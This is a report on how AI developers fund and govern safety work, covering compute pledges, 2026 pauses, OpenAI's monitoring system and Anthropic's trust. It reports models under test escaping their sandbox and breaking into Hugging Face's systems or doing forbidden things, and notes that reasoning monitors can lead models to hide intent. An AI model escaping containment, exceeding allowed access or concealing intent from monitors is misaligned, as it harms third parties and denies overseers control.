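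Above all, the work would arrive after the models it was meant for. In the second year the safety team was short 0.45 units of compute, which it might have used to study whether that year's model would deceive its users. By the fifth year the company could supply the missing compute with about 0.6 percent of its capacity, but customers would have been using the model for up to three years, and the company might have trained several later models with the same flaw. The result of one safety experiment also often determines which one to do next, so a team that gets four years' worth of chips at once can't do four years of research in a few months.

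Postponing some spending is still sensible. Methods improve, newer chips do more for the same money, and AI agents may soon do research that now needs scarce specialists. Researchers may also learn more from an experiment on next year's model than from the same experiment on this year's weaker one. These are good reasons for a company to plan more spending for later years, as long as it sets those amounts in advance, but they don't justify supplying 5 percent a year after promising 20.

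### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best-documented example of a kept promise. The company's policy required them before it could release a model that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic put them in place in May 2025 and later said it had done so at "reasonable costs", but it had not published a budget for the work.

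The work involved much of the company. Karnofsky lists some of the tasks: building classifiers that block dangerous requests into the live products, making them cheap enough to run all the time, handling complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, deciding who should be exempt, and getting partners that sell Claude to use the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse in this way without something very much like the policy. The work got done, in his view, because everyone knew that the company's leaders wanted it and that a release depended on it.

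The evidence comes from Anthropic and one of its staff, and Karnofsky isn't sure that the result was worth the effort. The security half of ASL-3 is also less clear than the misuse half. Some employees thought the aim was to stop even skilled insiders with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought the company probably met. Whether Anthropic kept this part of the promise therefore depends on which reading is correct. He also worried that the focus on weights had led the company to underinvest in ordinary security, so putting resources into one promise can take them from other safety work.

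Companies have also kept several promises that didn't require them to give up a large amount of compute or delay a product for long. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments published reports on what their models could do, although Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models.

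These cases give only limited support to the claim that companies defer unfunded commitments. xAI and Google did defer promised documents, but those documents would not have cost much to produce on time. Anthropic narrowed one promise and withdrew another, for reasons that had more to do with technical difficulty and competition than with funding. OpenAI attached no measurable promise to its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge is the strongest evidence that a shortage of resources held back promised work, because several people described specific requests that managers had refused. There are no similar accounts from other companies, but that doesn't rule out shortages of staff or chips there, because outsiders couldn't see them without such accounts.

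Anthropic promised both ASL-3 and ASL-4 in the same policy, without a published budget for either. It carried out the first and abandoned its unilateral commitment to the second. The missing budget can't explain the difference. ASL-3 was achievable and Anthropic needed it to release a valuable product, while ASL-4 seemed close to impossible and no product needed it yet. A reserved budget would still make the most difference to work that no release depends on.

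## How incidents moved resources to safety work

In 2026, some developers found staff and compute for safety work within weeks, without a reserved budget, after their models caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases since July in which models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, so far without serious consequences.

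Normally, a safety team has to argue that its experiment is worth more than the sales or capability research it would displace. But after a breach or an alarming test result, the company may hold back a training run or a release, which frees the chips and people assigned to it. Managers can then move some of them to the problem, and must decide when the held-back work can resume.

The terms for resuming a paused training run affect how much help the safety team gets. Managers who want the run restarted have a reason to lend people and chips if it restarts when the safeguards meet a standard. If it restarts after two weeks regardless, they only have to wait. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that slowing down should mean giving a developer enough time to meet a safety bar, not imposing a fixed delay.

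### OpenAI's slowdown in August

The Hugging Face breach was one of two triggers for OpenAI's slowdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The other came on 7 August, when an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems by itself. Astra was not involved in the breach.

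OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and in the meantime ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. OpenAI later said in its post *Path to Astra* that the hold had lasted until 28 August. It does not appear to have published the run's original start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the hold delayed it.

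OpenAI meant the new monitoring to continue after the pause. It covers all training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above can use tools, and all inference with Astra, rather than only the highest-risk runs. One part of the system checks the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and classifiers check the model's internal state. Anything suspicious goes to an automated investigator, which can alert staff in safety, security and research. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time.

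That stopping rule gives other researchers a stake in safety staffing. If OpenAI has too few people on call to check alerts, its own research runs stop, and the affected researchers have a reason to ask for more safety staff. They also have a reason to ask for fewer alerts, which OpenAI could arrange by making the monitor less sensitive. Even a sensitive monitor has limits. OpenAI found in earlier research that monitoring a model's reasoning doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent.

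### What the 20 percent covers

OpenAI said the system uses compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored". Its share of OpenAI's total compute therefore depends on how much of that total is monitored. If a company has 100 units of compute and the models it monitors use 15 of them to produce output, monitoring takes 3 units, or 3 percent of the total. If the monitored work grew to 40 units, monitoring would take 8. OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate monitoring's share of the total.

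Inference here includes running the model during training as well as answering customers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each task before the developer adjusts the model, so a training run includes a lot of inference. A spokesperson said the monitoring cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent, which was for a fixed amount of compute. The cost of monitoring scales with the amount of inference monitored, so if that triples, the cost triples too, without a safety manager having to request a bigger budget. This makes the safeguard's funding more secure, though OpenAI could still cut it by monitoring fewer models or tasks. Lower spending wouldn't necessarily mean weaker monitoring, since a cheaper monitor might work just as well.

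Monitoring also has a narrower purpose than the research OpenAI promised in 2023. It can detect a model misbehaving, but it doesn't by itself show developers how to train a model that behaves well.

In September OpenAI's Mark Chen told MIT Technology Review that 5–10 percent of the company's compute had moved to safety work. If he meant all of OpenAI's compute, that is a big shift. In Anthropic's July sample week, all of its safety work took up about 6 percent of research compute, which is only part of the company's total. Chen's figure doesn't show how much compute OpenAI's safety work now has, because it leaves out the share before the move. Safety work would now have 7–12 percent if it started at 2 percent, and 13–18 percent if it started at 8 percent.

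The shift may also include compute used for monitoring. If the monitored work used 25 to 50 of OpenAI's 100 units of compute, monitoring would take 5 to 10 units. That could account for the whole shift, leaving nothing extra for alignment research. No public evidence shows that this happened, but OpenAI could rule it out by reporting compute for monitoring and alignment research separately.

### Anthropic from April to November

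Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began shifting about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the July incidents. Their new work included reliability and privacy, so some of it may not be safety work in the sense used here. Anthropic also tightened access to its systems, for example by blocking most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

The April date suggests that managers were already worried about a different kind of security problem. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post highly critical of Anthropic, the company announced Mythos that month, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and an unauthorised group gained access to it the same day. The breach could explain some of the reassignments, but Anthropic may have planned them earlier.

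In August, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. By early September, Fortune had reported that Anthropic, too, had paused some training for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a broader slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

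On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

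More than 100 people is about 2 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and the 150 product engineers are about 3 percent. But the latest reassignments alone could nearly double the safety staff if Glass.ai's March count of 119 was right. Anthropic says that count was too low, which would make the proportional increase smaller.

#### A delay without an incident

Amodei said the delay was a way to meet a higher standard, and that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted it. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the two essays suggest that another company's failure helped change Anthropic's general policy, and that Anthropic then delayed this model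 without a new failure of its own.

The prospectus supports part of this account. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This is probably the same delay. If so, Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay, and before its shares began trading on 19 November.

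#### What the delay frees and costs

Delaying pretraining frees chips, but those chips don't automatically go to safety researchers. Customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, so the company could earn money during the delay by selling them the computing capacity it would have used for pretraining from November. Anthropic does not appear to have said how it is using the chips.

The cost would come later, in lost sales, if the new model reached customers six weeks late. If the model would add 5 percent to Anthropic's revenue, an invented figure from the earlier example, the delay would cost about $390 million. That is roughly as much as the company's safety compute may have cost in the whole first half of the year.

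How much a six-week delay matters depends on how fast the company is improving its models. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in about 92 weeks at the old pace. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, so it lost less progress than a complete halt would have caused.

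Anthropic is also delaying the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. Amodei called the delays "costly", according to Scripps News. Anthropic has kept releasing other models, including updated versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, which gives them a short head start. If clearance takes 10 days, the head start is four days.

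The wait probably slows capability research only slightly, because those researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 10 percent faster, two weeks without it would set them back by less than a day and a half. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and he wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days.

The rule also depends on separating safety work from capability work, and the line between them is blurred. If a study served both purposes and Anthropic classed it as safety work, it could start on the first day after clearance. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws this line itself, and that the essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

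### Starting points, end dates and proof

The companies described some measures more precisely than others. Most of the measures have no public starting point, and few have a firm end date.

| Measure | Starting point | End | Records that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause in reinforcement learning | Amount of training unknown | After two weeks | Training logs |
| OpenAI: hold on its largest run | Planned start date unknown | 28 August | Planned and actual start dates |
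| OpenAI: wider monitoring | Highest-risk runs only | None given | Share of all compute under monitoring |
| OpenAI: 5–10% of compute moved | Earlier safety share unknown | None given | Safety compute before and after |
| Anthropic: about 150 engineers moved | Earlier security staff unknown | None given | Records of staff time |
| Anthropic: pause in some training | Amount of training unknown | After several weeks | Training logs |
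| Anthropic: pretraining delay | November | January, or later if progress is unsatisfactory | Dated plan and actual start |
| Anthropic: 100+ more staff moved | Dozens moved before; total unknown | None given | Records of staff time |
| Anthropic: hold on general release | Planned release dates unknown | When misuse classifiers improve | The standard the classifiers must meet |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | No wait | None given; the wait may get longer | Log of jobs using the new model |

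Google and Meta do not appear to have published comparable figures for staff or compute that they moved after their own incidents.

In every case the company holds the records. Embedded evaluators could in principle inspect them, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Anthropic's pretraining delay has the best outside support so far, because it appears in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that the company did move something. But the prospectus can't confirm that pretraining was due to start in November or that it will begin in January.

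### Why the companies acted

Both companies say they acted out of concern about their models, and some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI responded partly to a test result, before Astra had harmed anyone, and it held back its largest planned run. Even though the company was preparing to sell shares, Altman volunteered that its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

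Legal and commercial risks would also have pushed both companies to move resources to safety work. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, which could bring lawsuits and investigations whatever its leaders thought about long-term risk. Much of the new security work also protects the developer's own property. Anthropic's restricted clusters make model weights harder to steal, and the company plans to move more research into them to protect its algorithmic secrets. A company with no interest in safety would still pay for that. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's alignment work, so the number of people who moved to alignment rather than security would be good evidence of its motives. Anthropic does not appear to have published separate figures for the two.

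In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using reputation to spread safety practices. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may well work, but it also means that Anthropic gains recruits by announcing safety measures, including ones that cost it little.

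Investors apparently didn't react badly to the delay, since the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November. The rise is weak evidence that the essay pleased them, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay. Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, but concedes that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic has launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any statement would appear close to one or the other.

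There is less evidence of pressure from employees. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. Losing them may have worried OpenAI's leaders, but it also shows that a company can move compute to safety work while losing people who know how to use it. Anthropic's staff may have more influence now. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, nearly all of them became millionaires when the company listed its shares, so they can more easily afford to leave over a disagreement than the OpenAI employees who feared losing their shares in 2024.

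All of these motives probably contributed, but some would fade sooner than others. Legal exposure should shrink as investigations close, and a company gets most of the reputational benefit when it announces a measure, rather than during the months of work that follow. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but he told Axios that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

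### Signs of a lasting shift

The planned start of pretraining in January 2027 will test whether Anthropic's reassignments last. The pretraining team gave up people while its next big run was on hold, and it will probably want them back when the run begins. If 100 people return after six weeks, safety work will have gained less than 12 person-years, including the time they spent learning new jobs, compared with 100 if they stay for a year. Anthropic could show whether the reassignments lasted by reporting after six and twelve months how many of these people still spend most of their time on safety, and whether it has made their posts permanent.

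Repeated measurements of safety's share of compute would be more useful than another announcement. If Anthropic's shift is real, safety's share of its research compute should stay well above July's 6 percent under the same definition, including in weeks when no release is near. OpenAI would first have to disclose what share safety work had before the 5–10 percent was moved, then publish the updated share after its next large training run.

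Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls. A developer could make its pacing predictable and verifiable by publishing, before its next incident, which test results will stop a training run, how many people and chips will then move to safety work, and what must be true before the run resumes.

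Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Extending the delay just after a rival released a stronger model would be better evidence of a lasting change than a delay that carried little competitive risk.

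## What company officers, boards and trustees can stop

Anthropic's executives chose to delay their next model, and they will also decide when the delay ends. The staff who review releases, the directors above them, and the bodies that choose directors (a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI) also have some power over such decisions. How well they can protect safety work depends on whether they can see the safety budget, approve or block it, and delay a release, and on who can remove them.

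### From test to release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the usual steps of a release decision. Staff first test a model for dangerous capabilities and write a report on the results. If the model reaches the "high" threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior safety staff from across the company, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

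OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can argue against a release but can't stop one. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, so an executive who receives unwelcome advice has a say in who serves on the group afterward.

This process works well when a required safeguard is missing. Suppose tests show that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the second report shows that the filters meant to block requests for such help miss one in five. The reviewers can see the problem, and engineers can estimate that fixing it will take three weeks. The manager who wants to launch the model then has a strong reason to find engineers to fix it.

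Reviewers have a much harder time noticing that research is missing when the company decided not to fund it in a budget meeting long before the review began. Suppose that a year earlier the company turned down a request for chips to study whether its models behave differently when they suspect a test. The reports contain no results from that study, the framework doesn't require any, and the model passes every required test. A careful reviewer might still ask whether the model recognised the tests, but answering could take a year and the launch is next week. The reviewer has to either oppose a release that meets all the rules or let it go ahead with the question open.

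A release review can also come too late because staff often use a model before customers do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. Calvin considers the framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it supplements. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. That flexibility matters more as models do more of Anthropic's own research, because a flawed model could affect its successors before anyone reviews it for release.

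### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for making its safety framework work. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share the decision, and the reports behind it, with the board and the company's trust before proceeding. The officer also had to oversee how the company carried out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources".

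Few developers have come this close to naming a person responsible for safety resources, and OpenAI's Superalignment pledge named no one. But the 2024 policy did not specify how much was sufficient, and it gave the officer oversight of the allocation rather than control over it. If the officer thought a team needed 500 chips and the head of research offered 100, the policy did not establish whose view would prevail.

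Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and one of the company's seven founders, took the post in October 2024. A founder, like Sutskever at OpenAI, may have enough influence to win compute for safety teams. However, a chief science officer has reason to want the next model finished, and a founder owns a great deal of stock. An officer with no other job and no shares would be more independent but might have less influence.

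### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and since then it has published its safety plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One early goal was to start research projects on unconventional ways to secure the company's systems. Another was to develop a largely automated method of attacking those systems that would find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme had.

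Anthropic sets these goals and said it would publicly grade its own progress towards them. Because the goals aren't binding, missing one causes the company some embarrassment but doesn't automatically delay a model or reallocate any chips.

Even so, a dated public goal helps the people working on it. A security manager who is short of engineers in August can point out that the company has promised a result by October and will have to grade itself on it. Outsiders learn less, because if Anthropic misses the goal, they can't tell whether 20 engineers found the problem unexpectedly hard or two engineers were too few. The company could show which happened by publishing the planned and actual staff time and compute for each goal.

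### Reporting a broken rule

Staff who think their employer has broken its own safety policy need someone to tell. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised a way to report possible non-compliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board when the report concerned the officer. OpenAI's framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy and promises to investigate reports of non-compliance. (Legal protection for whistleblowers is separate from these company rules.)

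These channels are only as useful as the rules staff can cite. An employee who learns that a manager skipped a required test has a clear complaint, but a researcher who waited four months for chips probably doesn't, because no rule said when they had to arrive. At Anthropic the researcher could have cited the 2024 duty to oversee "sufficient resources", but the officer receiving the complaint would also have judged what was sufficient. A funded commitment would make such complaints much easier to settle. If the policy promised the team 500 chips from March, anyone could check in April whether the team had them.

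The board also receives only some reports. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the officer had to tell the board promptly about non-compliance that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. A single delayed experiment would hardly meet that threshold, and neither would a twentieth if the officer considered each delay separately.

### OpenAI's committee and foundation

OpenAI's board once had more formal power than almost any other in the industry. Its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so they were free to fire Altman in 2023. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return along with Microsoft and other investors, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

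The episode showed that a legal power can fail when the people needed to run the company won't accept its use. It also suggests that firing a chief executive is a poor way to protect a budget. No sensible board would fire one for giving a safety team 100 chips when it had asked for 500. Managers know this, so the threat has little effect on ordinary decisions about compute.

OpenAI created a more specialised body, the Safety and Security Committee, in May 2024, the month it dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was a member at first. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

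The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could challenge the change because a non-profit controlled the business. They agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it.

Under the terms that Delaware published, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive the information its directors get.

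The company's directors must also decide safety and security matters by considering only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this is stronger than a duty to balance the two, but the rule leaves open what counts as a safety matter. Releasing a dangerous model clearly counts, but giving 30 of the company's 100 units of compute to a new product looks like a commercial decision, even though it may leave the safety team with 2 units instead of 5.

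Kolter can see the safety budget if it is in the company's board papers, but OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it is. The published terms do not give his committee a vote on the budget. The committee could probably use its power to require safeguards to demand that OpenAI staff a monitoring team before a launch, but it would be hard to justify using that power to get compute for research on models three years away. The committee could at least ask how much of the 2023 compute pledge OpenAI has supplied, since Kwon said the pledge covered safety work across the company.

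Its independence also depends on the Foundation. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who didn't. Even then, most of the people who supervise the company on the charity's behalf could still be the company's own directors.

### Anthropic's trust

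Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to put some directors beyond investors' control. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and is set up to insulate them from financial interest in the company. It holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

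Anthropic's trustees can't set a budget or order a delay. They also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They have to act through the directors they choose. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on how to increase AI's benefits and manage its risks, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*, but the leaders can ignore that advice.

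The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" directors who make up a majority of the board. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who would give it a majority, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director. The founders are likely to control the committee, and Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

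Suppose the trustees want the board to delay a release until a neglected safety study is finished. Their three directors vote for the delay and the three elected by other shareholders vote against it, so the seventh director decides. If that director also votes against it, the trustees can replace their own three directors, who already agree with them, but they need the committee's consent to replace the seventh. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

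The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they are likely to notice. In July 2026 the trust had four members, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic planned to add a fifth. None of the four is an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic lists AI safety among the expertise the trust should have. In a separate commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

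Appointing generalists as trustees may be reasonable, since many of the decisions the trust could face concern law, politics and the economy. But generalists depend more than specialists would on what the company tells them. A former central banker can easily understand a table showing how much compute was requested and how much was approved. Without that table, the trustees would need some other way to learn that a study of deceptive models had been waiting for compute since spring.

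The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, CIOL reports. This protects trustees from investors, who can't simply vote in replacements. But trustees who lost interest in safety could also keep choosing people like themselves.

### The founders' share

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that a later draft added a special share for the founders that wasn't in the first. A company owned by the seven founders holds this single Class F share. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues.

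Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of them can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as everyone else's votes. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears once enough founders have left.

The founders can also override the trust if the employees support them, according to Mowshowitz. Employees get votes on certain special matters through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged the most may care more than their colleagues about the company's mission, though the charities they support also receive more if the share price rises.

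Having some way to override the trust is defensible, because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make a terrible mistake that nobody else could correct. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without its consent, and that the required majority would rise as those powers grew. Longterm Wiki, a site that uses a language model to check its entries, gives 85 percent of the voting power as one of the later thresholds, but that figure predates the stock market listing.

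The new arrangement is weakest in the kind of dispute that OpenAI had in 2023, when Altman returned because the staff sided with him against the board. Anthropic has given a similar alliance of founders and employees a formal vote. The trust can still resist outside investors, who hold less than half of the votes, but it is much weaker if the founders want to spend less on safety and the staff agree.

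These groups also have different financial incentives. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Each founder was due to keep about 3.2 percent of the Class A stock after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove it. The trustees therefore have less to gain from a faster release than the founders do, but they also have less control.

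Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which could be well suited to examining the safety budget. Its members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because Novartis also has to test products before selling them. But Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the committee sees a separate figure for safety spending or can stop a release by itself.

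Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share disappears. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes an outside takeover slower. That may protect Anthropic's safety work in the 2030s or later, but it does little for this year's budget.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large US developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 names several internal councils that may review the company's response when a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of the votes. Meta is also an ordinary corporation, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk also controls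 most of the votes.

A founder with that much power can protect safety work from investors or refuse to fund it, and nobody inside the company can easily overrule the decision. Meta's record on children's safety shows the second possibility. Activists raised the issue at its annual meetings for years while the company pushed back, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

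In the table below, "not public" means the company does not appear to have disclosed the answer. The entries for OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are based on OpenAI's 2025 policy and Anthropic's 2024 policy, both described above.

| Body | Sees the safety budget? | Can approve or block it? | Can delay a release? | Who can remove its members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
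| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Not public | No stated power | Can only recommend it | Company leadership, which appoints them |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Only if it is in the board papers the chair receives | No stated power, but can require safeguards | Yes | Probably the Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Foundation | Not public | Only through the company's directors | Yes, through the committee | Probably its own board |
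| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Oversees whether resources are sufficient | Yes, jointly with the chief executive | Not public |
| Anthropic: board | Not public | Yes, as part of the company's budget | Yes | Trust for three; other shareholders for three; trust and nominating committee for one |
| Anthropic: safety and risk committee | Not public | Not public | Not public | Presumably the board |
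| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not public | No | Only through directors | Not public; trustees choose new members |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Not public | Not public | Not public | Presumably management |
| Meta and xAI: boards | Not public | Yes, as part of the company's budget | Yes | Shareholders, with the founder holding most votes |

Several bodies in the table can delay a model, but none is publicly known to see a separate safety budget. The boards that approve a company's whole budget have the authority to protect safety work, but they may not have the information they need to do it. If management shows directors a single figure for research compute, the directors can approve 50 units without knowing whether safety gets 3 of them or 1.

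### Does public benefit status protect safety spending?

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Supporters can argue that the balancing duty gives directors room to make expensive choices. In Gadinis's view, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's high offer for the company because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests. Anthropic has also warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so shareholders can't later claim that a costly delay surprised them.

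Anthropic has made some expensive choices of this kind. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company a lot, including strict filters against biological misuse and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they did, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The stronger case is that the status only permits safety spending. The Harvard forum's account says the legal form "allows" directors to pursue the mission alongside profit. Anthropic's prospectus is firmer and says the company is "required to balance" the different interests. But a board that considered the evidence carefully could meet that requirement whether it gave safety 1 percent of research compute or 20 percent.

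Companies without public benefit status can also spend heavily on safety research. US courts rarely second-guess a board's research budget, and directors can usually justify safety work as protection against lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Public benefit status therefore matters more when someone tries to buy the company than when managers allocate its computing chips.

The people who can enforce the balancing duty also have little reason to do so. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 percent would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and many investors could meet it. But most of them want a higher share price, and people an unsafe model might harm can't sue under this rule unless they own enough stock. A court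 would also defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement could have approved their decision.

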